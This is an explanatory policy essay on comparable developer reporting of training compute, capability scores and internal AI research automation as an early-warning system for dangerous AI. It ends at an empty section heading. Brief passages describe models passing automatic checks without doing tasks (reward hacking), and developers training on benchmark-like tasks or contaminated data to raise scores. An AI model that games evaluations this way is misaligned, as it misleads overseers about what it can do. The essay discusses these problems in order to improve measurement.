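# Comparable reporting of AI capabilities, compute and safety across developers as an early-warning system

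## What an early warning needs from developers' data

Frontier developers are the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Governments and outside researchers want notice before one of these companies builds a model that could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or take over the work of AI research. An early warning is a signal of such a change that arrives in time to act on it. These companies hold most of the data needed for such a warning, and each measures in its own way. Under comparable reporting, a proposed remedy, developers would regularly supply the same figures, calculated by the same rules, on the computing power they use, what their models can do, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well they keep their systems under control.

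### The 2021 proposal

The idea goes back to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), in which Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments should build a permanent capacity to measure AI. They complained that governments kept finding out late. Facial recognition, faked video and biased image software had all reached the market before regulators were ready, although researchers had been working openly on the underlying technology for over a decade. Governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they relied on occasional advice from experts, which was too slow. The field was already producing large numbers of test results, datasets and papers, but governments made no systematic use of them.

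Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, repeating the measurement to detect changes. Early warning, the last of six uses they listed, needs monitoring. In their example, the more computing power a developer uses to train a language model, the greater the model's potential for benefit and harm, so a government that tracks which developers use large amounts will know who is about to have a powerful system. They also predicted that if governments did nothing, the information gap between state and industry would widen, and lawmakers, caught by surprise, would legislate in a hurry.

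One limit they set is now out of date. In a footnote, they said governments should look only at what an ordinary customer could see, without privileged access to company information (though elsewhere they allowed for confidential exchanges about security threats). Since then, companies have begun using their strongest models internally before customers get them, and an ordinary customer can't see that work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as cases, and cites company statements that AI now writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, meaning it did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised.

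### How a developer makes a frontier model, and where the figures arise

Developers can first report before training starts, when they have only a plan and the chips to carry it out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run. It argues that people often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it, so a government that wants earlier notice has to use the amount of computing as a stand-in for capability.

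In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining yields two figures. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, and pretraining loss is the model's average error when it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in text it has not seen.

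After pretraining, developers refine the model. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem and gets a reward for doing them well. Reinforcement learning can greatly increase capability without changing pretraining loss, as Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, pointed out in December 2026, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A government that collected figures only on pretraining could therefore miss a jump in capability.

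Developers keep testing a model as they refine it, and test it again when they think they have finished. A test score depends on both the model and elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget testers use to draw out the model's best performance.

Next, the company's own staff use the model, often to build its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this stage as upstream of public release, because what a company does with its internal models decides which public systems will exist and when. At this stage, figures on the work models do are as useful as figures on their abilities. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that capability tests may not reflect how far AI has taken over research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*,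 suggest asking how long internal models run without a person steering them, and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also suggest reporting test scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. Companies can produce such figures. In September 2026 Anthropic published measures of how much research Claude does, how the company supervises its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that safety work took 6% of the research computing in one week of July.

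Release comes last. Anyone can then test the model, but the company may already have been using it for some time. How much this matters became clear in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the released models alone allow a less alarming interpretation, in which capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise advanced at the old pace. That interpretation no longer fits when the internal models are included.

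Figures from the earliest of these stages give long notice but little information about any particular danger. A hacking test is far more specific, but it cannot be run until the model has been built.

### The parts of a warning system

Early warning has been studied for much longer for floods and storms than for AI. *Early warning system*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning by an official source, and preparedness to respond. If one fails, the whole system can fail. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) adds that a warning system works only if people act on it. By the same logic, a warning based on AI developers' figures needs an indicator, a baseline, a trigger, a recipient who can act, and enough lead time.

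An indicator is a figure that changes before the event it warns of. A baseline is how that figure would move if nothing unusual were happening, and establishing one takes past data. A score of 140, for example, means little to a reader who doesn't know whether last quarter's was 138 or 120. Good indicators are still scarce. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the field has no real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid capability gains, and calls for standardised ones.

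A trigger is a preset value at which somebody has to act. For example, Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says the company will run "early warning evaluations", each with an "alert threshold" that flags when a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) explains that a preset trigger settles who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when action will be needed. Many of the newer figures lack a trigger. Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published figures on automated research would set off any limit.

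Technical discussions most easily forget that an early warning needs a recipient. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposed a central clearinghouse for early information-sharing among developers, US agencies and other companies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) proposed a government unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. An earlier American proposal on the Federation of American Scientists website describes the danger of having no such body: if nobody is clearly responsible for responding to a threat, defenders are unlikely to have enough time to prepare.

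That time is the lead time, the gap between the warning and the event. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that developers be required to report a capability at a level below the one where the risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 150, scores rise by 2 points a month, developers report every three months, and a government needs four months to respond. A model might pass the reporting level the day after a report, so up to three months can go by before anyone outside hears of it. With the four-month response, that makes seven months, so the reporting level has to be 7 × 2 = 14 points below the danger level, at 136. If the pace doubles, the same 14 points last only three and a half months, which is less than the response takes even if the news arrives at once. An acceleration shortens the lead time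 of every reporting level set for the old pace, so a change of pace deserves its own warning.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

A warning system can fail by signaling an event too late or not at all (a missed warning), or by signaling an event that never happens (a false alarm). Lowering the trigger reduces missed warnings but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same tradeoff for policymakers as an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may impose ineffective or even harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they leave society exposed.

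Missed warnings get more attention than false alarms. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), an essay by the person who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, reviews the September 11 attacks, the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. In each case the evidence existed and institutions did not act on it. The fault lay more with the institutions than with the warnings, so the essay's remedy, a weekly council whose assessment goes to one accountable White House official, fits the problem. But the list can't show how often such warnings turn out to be right, because it includes only disasters and nobody keeps a matching list of alarming memos that came to nothing.

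False alarms are also hard to count. If a government acts on a warning and the event does not happen, the warning may have been wrong, or the government's action may have prevented the event.

### Why the figures must be comparable

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each report how well their best model does software work on its own. Alder reports 72% and Birch 58%, but Birch may well have the stronger model because the two tests differ. Alder's test uses tasks that would take a programmer about an hour. Its model gets ten attempts at each, with tools that Alder built for the purpose, and the best attempt counts. Birch uses tasks that would take about a day, allows one attempt, and gives its model ordinary tools and a small computing budget. Next quarter Alder reports 81%. Its staff know that most of the rise came from allowing twenty attempts instead of ten, but to outsiders it looks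 like a large improvement in the model.

Suppose both companies then run the same tasks with the same tools, number of attempts and budget, and Alder scores 40% to Birch's 55%. Their order has reversed, although neither model has changed. Here, figures are comparable when a difference between them reflects a difference between the models or companies rather than in how they were measured.

A company's own series is still useful. As long as Alder leaves its test unchanged, the series shows Alder's progress, including any change of pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic likewise compares one developer with its own past. It cannot show whether OpenAI and Google sped up too, which matters for what a government should do. If every developer accelerates at once, the likely cause is shared, such as better chips or AI that helps with research everywhere, and lead times shrink for all of them. If one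 developer departs from the trend, it may have found something the others lack, or it may have changed its test. An outsider needs common definitions to tell these cases apart and to see which developer is ahead, and so which will probably reach a dangerous capability first.

Real figures have the same problem as Alder's and Birch's. The research group Epoch AI publishes a capability index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single estimated score. Anthropic adapted the index for internal use and added hundreds of tests, most of them its own, and the company's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to an online reference page titled *Epoch AI*. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that the danger thresholds developers publish also vary substantially, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed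 one.

### Reporting and inspection

Outsiders can get a developer's data through reporting or inspection. In reporting, the developer calculates defined figures and regularly supplies them to a government, an evaluator or the public. In inspection, the developer lets outsiders examine its models or records, or question its staff.

When METR inspected Anthropic, it received test scores for unreleased models and estimates of how models were progressing, and it interviewed researchers, according to Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said Anthropic invited METR because most research happens inside the companies, so outsiders struggle to judge its pace. Earlier in the year, METR had also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as its *Progress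 Report* (2026) describes. Wasil and colleagues propose making such access permanent, with resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.

A reporting rule sets the questions in advance, so every developer answers the same ones each quarter, whereas an inspector can follow up on anything that looks odd, including things that nobody thought to define. Inspectors can also recompute a reported figure from the developer's own records, and a measure they devise for one visit can become one that every developer reports.

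## How training compute is counted and what it can warn of

Lawmakers have adopted training compute more than any other figure that developers could report. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training a frontier model takes on the order of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP (10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model. A language model contains billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads its data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds up the results, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So

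training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For a model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10¹¹) trained on 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10¹³), the formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula includes only the active parameters.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

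Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. For example, 50,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same chips could train the 200-billion-parameter model in three weeks.

A developer has the data for both calculations, so an inspector can check one against the other. If a company reported 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that had occupied those chips for the full 90 days, more than three quarters of the work would be missing from the count. Outsiders usually have neither set of data and work from leaks. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analysed by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis suggested that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000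 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at one-third utilisation, training GPT-4 would have taken roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The hardware method can produce inconsistent figures because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Nvidia's older chips do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and its newer Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many, according to Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Unless the rules specify a number format, two companies could run identical clusters for the same 90 days and report figures that differ by a factor of two or four.

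### What a definition has to settle

Companies could differ most in how they count reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at each task, and the developer may use only some of them to adjust it. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six more, so the simple formula no longer fits. This mattered little when later training was small. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until recently most language models received about 100 times more compute in pretraining than afterwards. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much larger amounts of later training effective, and by one estimate the compute used for it could grow tenfold every four months.

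Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, is harder to account for. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but hadn't released it. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts that the company instead used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's output. Sonnet owed some of its ability to a training run that its own compute count would leave out. Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute should count toward the smaller one's total, but doesn't answer.

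The choice can determine whether a model falls under a law. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model above trained partly on 5 trillion tokens generated by a larger model with 10¹² active parameters. Generating those tokens took 2 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹² = 10²⁵ FLOP. If the larger model had trained on 40 trillion tokens, its training took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The smaller model's training compute is then 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the narrowest rule, 4.6 × 10²⁵ if the rule includes generating the data, and about 2.9 × 10²⁶ if it also includes the larger model's training. Only the last figure is above 10²⁶. The same question comes up in distillation, where a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one.

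However, including all upstream compute in each model's total can count the same compute more than once. If one large model helps to train ten small ones, its compute appears in all ten totals, and adding them up gives a figure far above what the company used.

A definition also needs a rule for failed runs and for further training of existing models. A developer may abandon a run halfway, or go back to a saved copy and repeat two weeks of training. It may also pretrain an old model further and release the result under a new name, which Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing. If the count restarts with each name, a series of modest updates can add up to a very large run that nobody reports. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, guards against this by adding the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run's total, but it doesn't mention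 synthetic data, as the preamble to the EU's AI Act does.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

When governments began writing rules for frontier models in 2023, compute had practical advantages over any test of ability. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will need before training begins, because it has to set aside the chips. Once defined, the measure is objective. More compute had also reliably produced more capable models until then. Large runs are hard to hide, and few companies can afford them. At the speed and utilisation in the example above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days takes about 32,000 chips.

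The two thresholds in common use date from 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued that October, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That was about five times the estimate for GPT-4, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold remains in use. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in American bills to the order and contrasts them with the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just below the estimate for GPT-4. Both thresholds cover models about as large as the biggest of 2023, or larger, but neither marks a point at which models become dangerous.

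### The December 2026 disclosure

Frontier developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, but Anthropic disclosed some information about its own on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is mainly about pretraining loss, but it also reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted by the LessWrong user backslashN. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added on X that these models were not just the small ones but included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". He also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

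McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's use of compute, and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own can miss capable models. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He wanted regulators to also look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

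The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov reads the statement as consistent with training compute above 10²⁶ for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable line, and probably for the newer Opus 5.5. If so, the American threshold still covers the company's strongest models. The models it misses are somewhat less capable, though some were at the frontier when they were released. This failure is milder than the headline figure suggests, but it is still serious for an early-warning system, because a model can be capable of harm without being the strongest in the world.

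The disclosure also shows that outside estimates are a poor substitute for reporting. Nesov, who estimates such figures in detail, had put the original training of the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit numbers, or about 50,000 chips' worth of compute. After Anthropic's statement, he cut his estimate to perhaps 25,000 chips' worth and had to revise his assumptions about number format, utilisation and model size to make his other figures fit.

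Anthropic had already moved away from the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, which McCandlish says it called a starting point when it supported SB 53. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ FLOP, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Anthropic acknowledges in the framework that 10²⁵ may not last either, because the compute needed for a dangerous model "may fall", and a threshold based on capability might then make more sense.

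### How quickly a threshold ages

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Better training methods, cleaner data and better model designs all raise it. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that it improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, then after *t* years it takes

10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ.

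After one year, the same capability takes 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The requirement falls below 10²⁵ FLOP once 6ᵗ passes 10, at *t* = log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. After two years it is 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a developer could complete in 90 days with about 900 of the chips in the example instead of the original 32,000.

So a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of progress in training methods. At a rate of threefold a year, it would offset 25 months. If AI-assisted research fit two years of progress into one, the cut would last less than eight months. The rate is also an average, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly. Nesov gives a less dramatic example from 2026. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and methods found since then have cut the compute needed by a factor of three, an equally good model would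 still take 10²⁶ FLOP today.

A regulator could keep lowering the threshold accordingly, but that would weaken the reasons for choosing compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a 90-day run needs only about 320 chips, which a great many companies and universities have. Tenobrus, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), prefers pretraining loss for this reason, calling it "directionally much better than just compute". Loss reflects gains in pretraining efficiency that a compute count misses, though it misses other things.

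### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is an earlier example of the same problem. OpenAI had historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model, which would have put GPT-5 at around 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 instead probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, but was still better at many useful tasks.

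Epoch AI's explanation starts with the new methods of late 2024, which let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model that once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training now needs $20 million and the same $2 million. This explains how a smaller model could do better, but OpenAI could presumably have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got better results still. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because later training at that size needs many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's coding models. OpenAI therefore pushed the methods as far as it could on a smaller model.

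A government that watched only the size of training runs would have been misled about both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 would have set off an alarm, yet many observers found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI itself thought it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 would have wrongly looked like a step back.

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. Developers could cheaply multiply the compute used for later training many times over while it was a small part of the total, but once it is a large part, multiplying it again means multiplying the whole budget. If that is right, compute is least reliable as a guide just after a breakthrough, when a warning would be most useful, and becomes more reliable again once each new method has matured.

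### What compute can still warn of

The modest case for compute thresholds is that they work as a first filter, a cheap way to decide which models to test at greater expense. Few of their defenders now treat them as a measure of danger. A false alarm costs only the price of a test, so it makes sense to set the threshold low and accept many false alarms. The EU's regulator can also designate smaller models directly, as CSIS notes, and so cover some that the threshold misses. Anthropic's test of revenue or research spending exempts small laboratories, but a small company that distils a powerful model could then stay below every threshold. A filter can help a government choose which large developers to examine this quarter, but it gives no warning of a dangerous model that somebody has built cheaply.

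The case for requiring notice before a large run is stronger. If a developer has to report when a run passes 10²⁶ FLOP, the 50,000 chips in the example reach that point on day 58 of 90, about a month before pretraining ends. If the developer reported its plan at the start instead, the government would have the full 90 days, plus the time for later training. Better algorithms make a fixed threshold less useful, but they don't weaken this kind of warning in the same way. Each gain in efficiency also makes the models from the largest runs more powerful, so a plan for an exceptionally large run still suggests that something new may be coming. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would occupy about 480,000 chips for three months at the example's speeds.

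That run has already shown why notice has to go to somebody outside the company. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the run would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, so that the company could improve security and alignment. He also proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks before each new training run, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The blog essay *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The author does believe that the schedule moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in a securities filing, where false statements carry legal risk. But a government that had received the planned size and start date in advance wouldn't have to infer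 the delay from a filing.

Reports of large training runs would not have revealed the jump in capabilities that came from reinforcement learning on models of ordinary size. A government would be more likely to detect such a jump if it asked for a company's total compute. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than its predecessor's, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Reporting a total also avoids most arguments over definitions, because the compute used for failed runs, synthetic data and the unreleased large model is all included and counted once.

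Total research compute may even give notice of efficiency gains, because researchers need it to find them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

(research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵.

Doubling a company's research compute alone speeds up progress by about 37%. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy them more compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's own share below half. The exponents in this calculation are assumptions, although Tadepalli maintains that the main result doesn't depend on them. Regular figures on research compute would let outsiders test the two accounts. This matters because a limit on compute would slow Anthropic much more if Tadepalli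 is right.

It is hard to decide which compute counts as research. Companies also use their chips to serve customers, which takes 44% of OpenAI's compute by one estimate that Transformer cites. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to set this boundary for a cap on the compute that companies use to make models more capable, but any reporting rule would face the same problem. They want a definition that holds up even when companies relabel their work to escape it, and they would rather include harmless work than leave out work that speeds progress. The simplest definition they consider counts everything an AI company does, but they reject it because it would give companies no reason to move compute into safety work or outside access. That objection is much weaker for reporting, which caps nothing, and a company could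 report its total compute along with its own breakdown.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, already includes such a breakdown. A California panel recommended in November 2026 that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

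The outlook for detecting small, hidden projects is worse. backslashN took the December disclosure as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumes, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and estimated that the strongest current models still need at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Even so, sixfold annual efficiency gains would reduce that requirement to 10²⁵ FLOP in 15 months.

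Training compute is more informative when a developer reports it alongside the model's capabilities. Suppose a company scores 140 on a capability index with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later reaches the same score with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its efficiency has improved sixfold, in line with the old trend. If it instead needed only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its efficiency has improved twentyfold, and its research has sped up sharply even though none of its training runs grew. This calculation works only if a score of 140 represents the same level of capability in both years.

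## Putting capability scores from different developers on one scale

Capability has no unit comparable to the FLOP for compute. Developers measure it by testing a model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and reporting the share it gets right. That share depends on the model, the benchmark and how the developer ran it. Researchers have two main ways to put results from different developers on a common scale. Epoch AI builds its index by inferring each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of all the models tested on it, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

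### Why raw scores mislead

A score of 60% is good on a hard benchmark and poor on an easy one. The range of scores a model can realistically get also differs between benchmarks. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a model below 100% even if it answers every question correctly, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

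A model's score also depends on elicitation, the methods and tools used to get its best performance. In January 2026 METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. METR scores a model by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 dropped from 94 minutes in the old software to 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The rise may be chance, but o3 did significantly better in the old software. On a larger set of tasks the differences almost vanished. But METR was trying to get the best out of each model both times, and two companies that each build their own tools could easily differ by more.

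A bigger computing budget lets a model reason for longer or try again. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and got mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A developer that averaged single attempts would report roughly 50%, while one that counted the best of many attempts would report close to 67% for the same model. The length of reasoning is harder to compare. Epoch AI lists one model as "GPT-5.2 (xhigh)" and another as "Claude Opus 4.5 (32k thinking)". The GPT label names only a setting, while the Claude label gives a token allowance, so a reader can't tell whether the two had similar budgets.

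Grading methods also differ. Most benchmarks rely on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. When METR had the work judged as a whole instead, the models did substantially worse. Models also sometimes pass the check without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. METR searches its results for this and has several people review the suspicious runs. A developer that skipped this review would get higher scores.

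Contamination means the training data contained the test. Suppose a model can solve half of a 100-question benchmark, but 20 of the questions and their answers were in its training data. It gets those 20 right and half of the other 80, so it scores 60%. Because of this risk, METR keeps some of its tasks private and runs them only through services that store no data.

Keeping the tasks private doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that developers were already training heavily on machine-learning problems and hacking exercises, which made up most of METR's tasks in the range that mattered at the time. By the post's count, that range had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's score noticeably. Training on similar tasks is a weaker objection than contamination, because a model that has practised thousands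 of hacking exercises really is better at hacking, and a government would want to know that. But its score is weaker evidence of skills that the developer didn't train.

Finally, benchmarks saturate. Once models score 98% or 99%, even a large improvement in ability hardly changes the score, and a benchmark that is far too hard has the same problem near zero. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a tradeoff in test design. Questions of similar difficulty separate models well, but only within a narrow range of ability. Varying the difficulty widely covers a broader range but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisy.

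### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index gives each model a single number for its capability, much as a chess player has a rating. Epoch AI extends the comparison to benchmarks, which get a difficulty on the same scale, as chess puzzles do. Each benchmark also has a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Then

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

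where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Solving for capability gives

capability = difficulty + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope.

Suppose Model A scores 73% on an easy test with difficulty 1 and slope 2. Since ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) is about 1, its capability is 1 + 1 ÷ 2 = 1.5. Model B scores 50% on a hard test with difficulty 2 and slope 1, so its capability is 2. Model B is stronger although its score is lower. The formula also predicts how each would do on the test it didn't take:

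| | Easy test (difficulty 1, slope 2) | Hard test (difficulty 2, slope 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (capability 1.5) | 73%, observed | 38%, predicted |
| Model B (capability 2) | 88%, predicted | 50%, observed |

In this example the difficulties and slopes were known. In practice Epoch AI has to estimate them from the same scores, which is possible only if some models have taken more than one test. Suppose Model A took only the easy test and Model B only the hard one. You could add 10 to both the hard test's difficulty and Model B's capability without changing any expected score. You could also subtract 10 from both, which would make Model B the weaker model. You couldn't determine from the data which values are right.

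A third model that takes both tests can put them on the same scale. If Model C scores 50% on the easy test, its capability is 1. If it then scores 27% on the hard test, and the slope is 1, the hard test's difficulty is 1 unit above Model C's capability, or 2. If the slope is also unknown, one shared model isn't enough, because a lower slope with a higher difficulty would fit the 27% equally well.

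Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about a fifth. From those scores they estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all together to make the squared gaps between expected and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Even when models share many benchmarks, the data can't determine where zero is or how large a unit is, so they set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

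The public index now uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian version of the method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best fit. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range contain little information about the model's strength. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes differ, so a model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

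At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's scores for the leading models were 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (interval 151.5 to 158.4), 152.0 for GPT-5.2 (149.0 to 157.0) and 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 (146.6 to 152.6). The intervals overlap, so the order of the three companies was uncertain. A common scale was still useful because it lets readers convert a gap in scores into time. On the paper's own scale, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth-best model was less than five months behind the best. A government that learned of a dangerous ability at one company could have expected several others to have it within half a year, if they kept to the trend.

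### What a single number leaves out

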